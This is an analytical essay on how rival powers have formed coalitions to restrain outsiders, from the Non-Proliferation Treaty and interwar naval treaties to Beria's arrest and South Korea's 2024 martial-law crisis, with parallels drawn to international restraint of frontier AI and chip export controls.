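In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

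The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with states banning and destroying the weapons before agreeing on controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its own bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States was still armed. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have disarmed before it could check on Soviet laboratories. American scientists would still have known how to make bombs under either plan. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

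In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both helped some of their allies with nuclear technology, and the United States also stationed weapons in allied countries. But France tested its own bomb in 1960 and withdrew its forces from NATO's command in 1966. China broke with Moscow and tested a bomb in 1964. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that this experience changed both superpowers' minds about helping allies get nuclear weapons. They could have pushed for a nonproliferation treaty a decade earlier, but at that time each expected to gain from arming selected clients.

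West Germany was the hardest issue in the negotiations. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries. The Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germany some control over the missiles, and the United States eventually dropped the idea. The two governments settled on an article that forbids nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone. American weapons could stay in Europe as long as Americans controlled them.

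The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, while the United States and the Soviet Union were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a think tank, describes the treaty's "grand bargain": the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the other members keep their promise. Seven weeks after the signing, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed American ratification but did not stop it.

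### A cartel and a bargain

Political scientists had described the treaty either as a cartel, in which the strong forced everyone else to stay weak, or as a bargain that most countries were glad to accept. Coe and Vaynman combine the two in a formal model. In it, most states prefer a world where few countries have the bomb to one where they and their neighbours all have it, so they comply willingly as long as others do. A few want the bomb regardless, and someone has to coerce them, or their neighbours would feel less safe and might start programmes of their own.

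Suppose, with invented numbers, that halting the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 100 units of effort to each superpower. Coercing one state takes 10 units in total if both superpowers take part, or 20 if one acts alone and the other doesn't interfere. If eight states need coercing, the superpowers each contribute 40 units, well below what the result is worth to them. One acting alone would need 160, which is more than the result is worth. If fifty states need coercing, each superpower would have to contribute 250 even with the other's help. The cartel therefore needs a bargain attractive enough that few states resist, and joint coercion to deal with those that still do.

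Each superpower also had to be sure that the other would not exploit it. If one disciplined its own clients while its rival armed others, it would end up with the weaker alliance. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), where historians and political scientists review Coe and Vaynman's work, Elisabeth Roehrlich notes that the pair speak of "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain states. In 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Western governments pressed South Africa, which called off the test but went on building bombs in secret.

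Coe and Vaynman also assembled a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found that the reactions support their theory. This is better evidence for the cartel than for the bargain, because reactions to defiance can show whether the superpowers acted together but not why most states never defied them.

### Bribes and threats

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models what it takes to make a state sign. Call the intensity of its rivalry with a neighbour z and the cost of building a bomb c. If it alone has the bomb, it gains z − c. If only its neighbour does, it loses z. If both build one, each loses c, and if neither does, each gets 0. The nuclear powers offer a reward a for joining and threaten a penalty d for staying out. Whatever its neighbour does, the state should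 join if

a + d ≥ z − c.

If a bomb costs 2, a state with a rivalry of 3 needs a combined reward and penalty of 1 to join, and a state with a rivalry of 10 needs 8. Suppose twenty states have a rivalry of 3, five have a rivalry of 10, and the nuclear powers use only rewards. A single offer that would persuade every state would take 25 × 8 = 200 in rewards. A modest treaty with private deals for the five high-rivalry states would take 20 × 1 + 5 × 8 = 60, plus the effort of negotiating those deals. The superpowers did roughly the second, as the table shows.

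| How much a state would give up by complying | What the superpowers used | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Little | The treaty's own terms | Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Sweden |
| More | Protection, aid or a specific threat | Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt |
| A great deal | Exclusion and sanctions | Israel, India, Pakistan |

South Korea had arranged to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor South Korea was building, promised to keep American troops in the country, and got the sale cancelled. Sweden had no superpower protecting it and could have built a bomb fairly quickly. Its prime minister told the United States in 1963 that Sweden's decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. His answer fits Coe and Vaynman's claim that willing states comply only while they expect others to be stopped from getting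 the bomb.

But a state can sign, collect the reward and then cheat. In Verdier's model, cheating goes undetected with probability q, and a state that gets caught loses its reward a and suffers a penalty s. The state complies only if a + s is at least (z − c)/(1 − q), so poor verification makes cheating more likely unless the coalition offers larger rewards or imposes larger penalties. If a state needed a reward of 8 to join, the reward and penalty must total at least 16 for it to comply when it has an even chance of hiding a bomb project, and at least 80 when it has a nine in ten chance.

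Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player, so the model explains how powers that already agree should divide up their bribes and threats. Coe and Vaynman's account is more useful here because it addresses the harder question of whether the powers would agree in the first place.

### Competition among suppliers

Weapons programmes also need equipment and materials, which other countries may be willing to sell. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) divides the participants in this trade into buyers, suppliers, and "thwarters", the great powers that try to limit what suppliers sell. Competition among suppliers helps buyers, because each supplier fears losing the sale to another with looser conditions.

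The nuclear export market played a key role in India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed how dangerous competition between exporters had become. The next year, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. The superpowers were also almost the only suppliers of nuclear fuel until 1977, so they could require buyers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept inspections of all their nuclear plants.

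Gheorghe expects thwarting to work best with one dominant power, less well with two, and worst with several. Gheorghe also expects intense rivalry to make it harder. The table compares these predictions with the number of states that acquired the bomb. Gheorghe's count for the early Cold War includes the United States and the Soviet Union, but the last column leaves them out.

| Period | Great powers | States that acquired the bomb | Without the two superpowers |
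|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in bitter rivalry | 7 | 5 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, on better terms | 2 | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 1 |

If the superpowers themselves are left out, the rate falls only from one new nuclear state every six years to one every eight, which weakens the case that their improved relations made the difference. The larger drop came after 1991, when the United States no longer had an equal. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of that period, likewise finds that competition between two superpowers had given hold-outs room to evade pressure, whereas American dominance helped make the treaty permanent in 1995. There are so few cases that one more nuclear state would change the pattern. Still, the record gives some reason to think that a single strong leader restrains outsiders better than two rivals do, which is a problem for anyone who wants the rivals to check each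 other.

### Striking, settling or keeping quiet

When rewards and threats fail, the leaders have to decide whether to attack. Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that is working on a bomb and another that can see its progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent, then attacks. If it learns of a breakthrough too late, the other state gets the bomb. If it overestimates the progress, it may fight a war over a programme that was far from success.

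Suppose a state would lose 100 units if a rival got the bomb, and 40 units if it launched an attack that was certain to prevent this. It should attack once it puts the chance of an imminent bomb above 40%. If it attacks when it puts the chance at 50%, and its estimates are sound, half of those attacks will be mistakes because no bomb was imminent. In negotiations, a government that expects to be attacked before it can finish a bomb has good reason to give up its programme for small concessions, while one that expects to finish unnoticed will demand more than anyone will offer. Good intelligence therefore prevents mistaken wars and makes deals easier to reach.

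Enforcers don't always want others to know what their intelligence has found. According to *Spotlight's harsh glare*, a paper on publicity and international order, a state that wants to protect a set of rules will publicise a violation it thinks it can reverse. If it thinks it can't, it may hide what it knows, because the news may encourage others to break the rules too.

The United States tried to stop its friends Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons. When this failed, as Maddux recounts from work by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, it persuaded them to conceal what they had and refrain from testing. This may have kept their neighbours from responding in kind. But a government might hide a violation to protect the treaty or to protect a friend, and its coalition partners would have trouble telling which. Hiding violations also undermines Weingast's remedy,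 in which members respond together because everyone can see that someone has crossed a line.

### How well it worked, and why it began

More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. South Africa also built them but later dismantled its arsenal. Diplomats who negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s expected many more countries to arm.

It is harder to say how much credit the coalition deserves. The states that readily sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty are often those that least wanted the bomb, and they might have gone without it anyway. Earlier studies found little effect. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, but they infer this from their theory, and nobody can know how many bombs states would have built without it. South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence that the coalition mattered, because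 American pressure stopped work already under way there. But these cases also show that much of the restraint came from one superpower managing states that depended on it.

Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, then withdrew and tested a bomb. In the first three cases, a superpower put other goals ahead of stopping the programme. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The Soviet Union didn't criticise India's test in 1974, because West Germany had by then accepted the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States made a nuclear deal with India.

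The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in the forum, accepts that the collusion happened but uses this history to question Coe and Vaynman's claim that trouble with France and China caused it. In his view, the Soviet Union was gradually catching up with American nuclear strength, and once each could devastate the other, both needed to make Europe less dangerous, above all by keeping the bomb from West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

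The Soviet evidence seems to me to favour Nuti on Germany, though France and China may well have mattered more in Washington.

The disagreement about why the superpowers cooperated matters for other technologies. If troublesome allies were enough to bring them together, today's leading actors might cooperate as soon as outsiders caused them enough trouble. But actors that still hope to pull ahead may not cooperate in time if the superpowers did so only once neither could expect to win.

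### Iran in 2026

Iran, which belongs to the NPT, agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States, Russia, China and three European powers negotiated the deal together, but the United States abandoned it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants, which can produce fuel for reactors or for bombs. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but never let inspectors see.

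The attacks damaged the programme, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. The inspectors no longer know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that this war has brought new attacks on the nuclear sites, but The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. An Iranian deputy foreign minister has refused access until the war ends permanently, and suspects that the request for inspections is a way to find out how well American weapons worked.

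The United States and China agree, at least in words, that Iran should not have nuclear weapons. After a summit in May, the White House announced that both presidents held this view, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) found that Chinese statements did not confirm it. China did confirm it in September, saying that both governments agreed Iran must uphold its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *How closer China-US ties and more Xi-Trump summits could work* (2026). Because China's wording refers to a commitment Iran has already made, it is easier to reconcile with China's support for Tehran than the White House version, which was that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon.

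Acting on the agreement has been harder. Trump asked Xi in September to stop supporting Iran, and the American ambassador said China had given assurances that it was not helping. But according to Al-Monitor's *Despite fanfare, Xi shows Trump no sign of breaking with Iran* (2026), China has little incentive to use its considerable leverage to help Washington, because it relies on Iranian oil. China did not join the United States, Britain, France and Germany in November when they jointly demanded that Iran let the inspectors back in (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

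This falls well short of the collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which neither superpower gave help or reassurance to countries seeking nuclear weapons. Iran's experience also gives other governments a reason to distrust such bargains. Iran accepted limits, lost the promised benefits when an American president reversed policy, and was later attacked, while North Korea, which built nuclear weapons, was not.

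### Three rivals instead of two

Russia and China used to do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Russia was a leading partner in the 2015 Iran deal and in UN sanctions against North Korea, and China helped make those sanctions work. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a policy brief from January 2026, describes how both became obstacles. Russia came to rely on North Korean and Iranian weapons for its war in Ukraine. China more than doubled its imports of Iranian oil after 2020 and has resisted further sanctions on North Korea. The brief also acknowledges that the United States damaged Russia's and China's trust by leaving the 2015 deal and bombing Iran.

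A third great power gives an outsider one more possible protector. If each power has an 80% chance of holding firm against a given outsider, and their choices are independent, two powers will both hold firm 64% of the time, but three only 51%. In practice their choices affect each other, and a power that sees a rival trading with the outsider will be less willing to give up its own trade.

Their own arsenals are another source of strain. The United States plans to spend about $1.7 trillion on nuclear modernisation, while China is expanding its forces and refuses to negotiate limits. In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risk, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Trump, Xi e Putin firmano una dichiarazione per ridurre il rischio nucleare* (2026). But Trump said afterwards that an agreement to limit the weapons would be difficult.

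American allies could also acquire nuclear weapons if they lose confidence in American protection. Dalton (2026) considers what would happen if the United States accepted this, and calls it "wishful thinking" to expect these weapons to solve the allies' security problems. If the United States let its allies arm, it would find it very hard to persuade China to restrain anyone else.

### How far the parallel reaches AI

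The nuclear record is good evidence that rivals can restrain outsiders without first settling their differences. The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing in Europe, Vietnam and space while they worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For the most part, each only had to restrain its own client states and avoid helping the other's enemies get nuclear weapons. The United States and China could do something similar with AI by controlling what their companies sell and telling each other about dangerous projects elsewhere, without opening their own data centres to each other.

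The leading states would probably need a bargain as well as a cartel, and it would have to be more generous than the nuclear one. A country that gives up the bomb can still have nuclear power and loses little else that its economy needs, but one that gives up frontier AI may lose medicines, economic growth and much of its ability to defend itself against hackers. By Verdier's reasoning, nearly every country would find it hard to comply, so the leaders would have to pay or coerce far more states. They could make complying easier by letting outsiders use advanced models under supervision, but outsiders would have reason to doubt that this access would last, given how the nuclear deal with Iran ended.

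The AI leaders' position is more like that of the superpowers in 1946 than in 1968. By 1968 both superpowers had such large arsenals that a few more warheads would not have let either dominate the other, so neither had to give up anything it still hoped to win. In AI, the United States is slightly ahead, both governments want to stay in the race, and a halt would raise Baruch's problem of who has to stop first. Their nuclear weapons may still protect them from each other, a protection the Soviet Union did not have in 1946. But if either government expects AI to overcome that protection, it has less reason to accept an outcome in which neither dominates.

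Governments may also have less time to act on AI than they had on nuclear weapons. Twenty-two years passed between Baruch's speech and the NPT, and the superpowers spent part of them helping other countries towards the bomb. Nuclear programmes also move slowly enough for an observer to watch and wait, as in Bas and Coe's model. An AI project that had automated its own research might complete the last stage in weeks, so a government that waited for clear evidence could easily act too late.

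The nuclear coalition could also fail several times without an outsider seizing power. North Korea's bombs make it dangerous to attack, but they have not enabled it to govern its neighbours. An outsider with a stolen AI model might be in much the same position, especially if the leaders had better models and far more chips. But if the first system to cross some threshold gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a single failure would be enough for an outsider to seize power. If twenty outsiders tried to build such a system, and the coalition had an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 36% chance of stopping them all.

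## Naval treaties, great-power concerts and pacts within states

Nuclear non-proliferation is only one case, and it concerns an unusual weapon. Great powers made pacts to restrain others, and sometimes themselves, long before 1945, and politicians and officers have joined forces against a dangerous colleague or president. Five of these cases help distinguish what was peculiar to nuclear weapons from what tends to happen to coalitions in general.

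### The Concert of Europe

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia renewed their alliance in November 1815, after more than twenty years of war with France, and agreed to meet regularly. Historians call the resulting arrangement the Concert of Europe. It first restrained France, which had to pay an indemnity and accept occupation by foreign troops. Three years later the allies withdrew those troops and let France join. After that, the five powers mostly restrained revolutionaries and small states, and to some extent each other.

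All five governments wanted to avoid another general war, and none was strong enough to defy the other four. But they disagreed about what might cause such a war. The rulers of Austria, Prussia and Russia thought that a revolution anywhere threatened their own thrones. British ministers, who answered to a parliament, worried more about a single power dominating the continent.

The disagreement became public in 1820, when revolutionaries forced the king of Naples to accept a constitution. The three eastern monarchies declared at Troppau that if a revolution in one state threatened others, they would reverse it, by force if necessary. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, objected that the alliance had never been intended to govern the world. Austria invaded Naples anyway in 1821 and restored the king's absolute power, and France did the same for the king of Spain in 1823. But in 1827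 Britain, France and Russia sank an Ottoman fleet to help Greek rebels.

Some historians think the Concert fell apart in these years, while others date its end as late as 1914. The five powers did negotiate Belgium's independence together in the 1830s, and they avoided war with each other until 1854, when Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War. They kept this peace for almost forty years partly because the Concert demanded little of its members, who could stay out of any intervention they disliked. A coalition against AI projects would have to demand more if one successful outsider might take over everything.

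The eastern powers treated a demand for a constitution in Naples as a threat to international order because it threatened them. Governments that can stop dangerous AI projects abroad might come to see a troublesome political movement the same way.

### The disarmament of Germany

After the First World War, the victors restrained defeated Germany through the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors travelled around the country to check that it complied. In 1919 the victors had overwhelming force, and Germany could do little to resist.

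But the victors soon wanted different things. France shared a border with Germany, had a smaller population and feared another invasion. Britain had the Channel and wanted Germany to recover as a trading partner. The United States never ratified the treaty, and France lost the American and British promise of protection that was supposed to go with it. The inspectors found violations, but left in 1927. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union let German officers train with aircraft and tanks on its territory. The victors had excluded the Soviets from the settlement, so they had little reason to protect it.

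In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription. Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa in April and agreed to resist further attempts to change the Treaty of Versailles. Nine weeks later, Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35% of the Royal Navy's tonnage, including submarines. Britain had not asked France or Italy for their consent, although the agreement set aside naval limits that all three had imposed.

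British officials had sensible reasons for the naval agreement with Germany. They expected Germany to build warships regardless, they also had to prepare for a war with Japan, and they thought the Royal Navy could beat a German fleet of the agreed size. But the agreement showed France and Italy that Britain would make its own terms. Weingast describes the same weakness in coalitions against a ruler, who can buy off one group while mistreating another. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France would not act without Britain, which was unwilling. Hitler renounced the naval agreement, which was supposed to be permanent, in April 1939.

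Everyone could see Germany's violations in 1935 and 1936, and the victors still had the forces to respond, but they did not agree on whether it was worth the risk. In 1923 France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, without meeting any military resistance. As Germany rearmed, enforcement became harder each year, which gave the victors another reason to put it off.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

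In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap American ships and naming the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. In February 1922 five countries signed a treaty that limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and capped each country's total battleship tonnage.

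| Country | Ratio | Battleship tonnage | Ships of the maximum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 5 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 1.75 | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 1.75 | 175,000 | 5 |

The members of the naval treaties were restraining themselves, since hardly anyone else could build such fleets. But the ratios bound some members more tightly than others. France's share was 35% of Britain's, so by accepting the same percentage for Germany in 1935, Britain allowed Germany to match France in battleships.

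Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of American strength because they believed an attacking fleet needed to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70%, but 1.67 times as strong at 60%. Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which meant an American fleet would have to fight far from a well-equipped base. The weaker party accepted an unequal limit because the stronger ones gave up something else that could have threatened it.

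The pact held because it saved its members money and because cheating on a large scale was difficult. A battleship took years to build, in a shipyard that foreign attachés could find. Some governments understated a warship's weight by a few thousand tons, but they could not hide an extra fleet.

Navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of these ships but not their number. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit on numbers in 1927, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on one until 1930, in London. A cap on the computation used to train AI would likewise give developers a reason to invest in whatever it did not cover.

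The London agreement angered many Japanese officers. The navy had split into a Treaty Faction, which thought Japan could not win a building race against the United States, and a Fleet Faction, which considered the ratios humiliating and dangerous. The Fleet Faction prevailed. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and young naval officers murdered the prime minister in 1932. Japan then demanded equality with the two largest navies, did not get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The treaty lapsed two years later.

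Japan could leave the treaty legally, and the others' main response was to build more ships of their own, so it had no need to cheat. The treaty had still prevented a battleship race for fourteen years, though it may deserve only part of the credit, since the American Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships anyway. The treaty's end also shows how much a pact between states can depend on a struggle inside one of them. Foreign governments could do little about which admirals Japan's government listened to, even though they could count its battleships.

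### The fall of Beria

When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, his lieutenants divided up his power. Georgy Malenkov became premier. Lavrentiy Beria took over a ministry that combined the ordinary and secret police and had its own troops. Beria's colleagues had seen him destroy many other officials and feared they would be next.

Nikita Khrushchev, a senior party secretary, sounded out the others separately. This was dangerous because any of them could have warned Beria to win his gratitude. If five people each had a one in ten chance of warning him, the plot would have stayed secret only 59% of the time. But even Malenkov, who had been Beria's ally, joined it. On 26 June the leaders denounced Beria at a meeting in the Kremlin, and armed officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, arrested him. The plotters needed the army because Beria's men guarded the building. A special court had him shot in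 December.

Weaker members removed a stronger one, as Acemoglu and colleagues would predict. In their example, the three remaining members then stay together, but Stalin's heirs did not stay united for long, mainly because their relative power changed. Khrushchev became head of the party in September 1953 and could influence who ran the provinces. Many of these provincial officials sat on the Central Committee, the large body that formally chose the leadership.

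Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955 but kept his seat in the Presidium, the party's ruling committee. In June 1957 he and two other veterans, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, won a majority there for removing Khrushchev. Khrushchev insisted that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. Zhukov sent military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev, and the three veterans lost their posts. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, whose power had begun to worry him. In March 1958 Khrushchev made himself premier as well.

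The collective leadership took five years to narrow to one man, Khrushchev, but he did not become another Stalin. He sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to manage a power station, when under Stalin they would probably have been shot. In 1964 his colleagues voted him out and let him retire on a pension. He had outmanoeuvred every rival, but he still needed thousands of party officials and officers to carry out his orders, and they had grown tired of him.

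### South Korea in December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of working with North Korea. His decree banned all activity by the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, and he sent soldiers and police to close it. Political scientists call this a self-coup, an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to keep or expand power. The people who stopped him commanded much less force than he did.

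The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. Yoon therefore had to keep at least 150 of them from reaching the chamber and voting. Some members climbed over the walls to get in. At 01:02, two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it at 04:30, about six hours after it began.

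Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, credits the defeat of Yoon's martial law to the crowds outside the Assembly, the half-hearted troops, the speed of the opposition and the members of Yoon's own party who voted against him. Sources put the number of those members at 18 or 19. The motion to lift martial law would have passed without them, since at least 171 votes came from elsewhere. Votes from Yoon's party mattered more in the impeachment, which needed 200 votes when only 192 members came from outside his party. A first attempt failed on 7 December because nearly all of his party stayed away. A week later the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, at least twelve from his own party.

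Kwak also points out that a vote to end martial law would have been practically impossible if the president's party had won more than half the seats in the last election.

Soldiers and officials gave the Assembly time to vote. A colonel who controlled the airspace over Seoul refused three times to let the army's helicopters through because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for, which delayed them by 40 minutes (Won, 2025, *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*). Soldiers broke into the Assembly building about 26 minutes before the vote. Without the delay, at the same pace, they would have had more than an hour to find the chamber and empty it. Another colonel, ordered to drag lawmakers out, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Military lawyers objected to the seizure of the election commission's servers, and the deputy head of the intelligence service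 ignored an order to help arrest politicians.

Other officials obeyed Yoon only in part. Won includes the national police chief among those who resisted, because he did not arrest lawmakers or track down the people on Yoon's list. But he also ordered officers to seal off the Assembly, and a court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison. The Assembly's police security chief got three years for restricting access, though he had quietly let some lawmakers in. Half-hearted obedience like this may be more common than open refusal, and it can still slow a plot down.

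To explain why so many people hesitated, a political scientist quoted in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) points to May 1980, when soldiers of the military government killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju. Commanders had also been told very little. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*, a translation of the judgment against Yoon, the defence minister had only hinted at their missions, to keep the plan secret and avoid resistance. This prevented leaks, but it also meant that officers had to work out that night what they were taking part in.

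The judges described the preparations as crude and found that Yoon had tried to limit the use of force. His soldiers never had to decide whether to shoot, so their restraint is weaker evidence than it seems. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, argues that many units obeyed and that a less amateurish attempt might have worked, partly because Yoon had put loyalists from his old high school in important commands. His troops took the election commission's buildings easily. Every refusal also depended on a person being able to refuse, which is why Forethought worries about AI that replaces reluctant soldiers and officials.

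Yoon's cabinet did not stop him from declaring martial law, because a council can restrain a leader only if he has to wait for its answer. Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast and left out nine others or told them too late. Several of the 11 say he simply informed them of his decision.

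The courts have since severely punished those involved. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. A ruling on his appeal is due in January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that his prime minister received 15 years and his defence minister 30.

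Another case concerns drones that Yoon sent over Pyongyang two months before the declaration. Prosecutors accused him of trying to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeals court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December. His lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish. If the prosecutors are right, a leader used the danger from an outsider, and tried to make it worse, to seize power at home. Leaders of an AI coalition could be tempted to do the same, especially if only they could see the intelligence about the outsider.

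### Comparing the five cases

The table compares the cases on four conditions, which are a looser version of the formal ones for a lasting coalition.

| Case | Shared threat | Visible violations | Stable relative power | Means to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Strong at first | Yes | Mostly, until the 1850s | Yes, against small states |
| German disarmament | Stronger for France than for Britain | Partly hidden, then open | No | Yes, but the victors held back |
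| Washington Treaty | No, but a shared wish to save money | Mostly | Until the 1930s | Only by building more ships |
| Fall of Beria | Yes, until his arrest | No, his colleagues acted on suspicion | No | Yes, the army |
| South Korea | Yes, for most of the Assembly | Yes, on live television | Yes, for one night | Yes, the Assembly and the courts |

Clear violations and the means to punish them are not enough to make an agreement hold. Germany's violations were the clearest of the three international cases, and its opponents could have punished them. A shared threat isn't strictly necessary either, since the Washington Treaty lasted fourteen years without one. The treaty saved its members money every year.

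The two coalitions within states had an easier task in one respect, because Beria's colleagues had to stay together for only a few weeks and South Korea's lawmakers for a few hours. The pacts between states had to survive decades in which fears faded and some members grew faster than others. A coalition that had to stop one AI project during a short crisis would be more like the coalitions within states, but one that had to keep everyone from building superintelligence for decades would face the problems that broke up the pacts between states.

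Five cases are too few to establish which conditions matter most. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, so most combinations don't appear in the table. The sample is also skewed toward famous cases. Historians write much less about coalitions that nobody managed to form than about treaties that governments signed, and a pact that deterred every challenger may leave little to write about. Much of the story of Beria's arrest comes from the men who arrested him, who had good reason to exaggerate the danger he posed.

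Political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups, so South Korea's is one of at most nine failures. They find that failure usually comes when military and party elites desert the leader, and they consider it very unusual that Yoon acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders.

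Even this count leaves out leaders who wanted to seize more power but gave up when they realised that their generals would refuse. If there were 100 such leaders, a number chosen only for illustration, the people around the leader would have prevented a self-coup in 109 of 146 cases (75%), rather than in 9 of 46 (20%).

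## Whether outsiders can be held back in practice

A coalition that holds together must still be able to stop an outsider from building or stealing a dangerous system. Almost all the evidence on this comes from American efforts to restrain China, which is one of the two leaders. A weaker outsider would have less money and probably no chip industry of its own. But to seize power it may need only one good enough system and the chips to run it, whereas China wants a whole industry.

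### Chips and the machines that make them

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since then 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The export controls have had gaps from the start. Nvidia altered its chips slightly to fit under the first limits and kept selling them to China, as Heim recounts in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon at a chip's core) for a company acting for Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Together, the altered chips and the dies gave China about as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

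Smugglers also supply China with AI chips. American prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Super Micro routed $510 million worth of servers to China. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, the smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Nvidia often leaves such inspections to local salespeople, who have a reason not to check closely.

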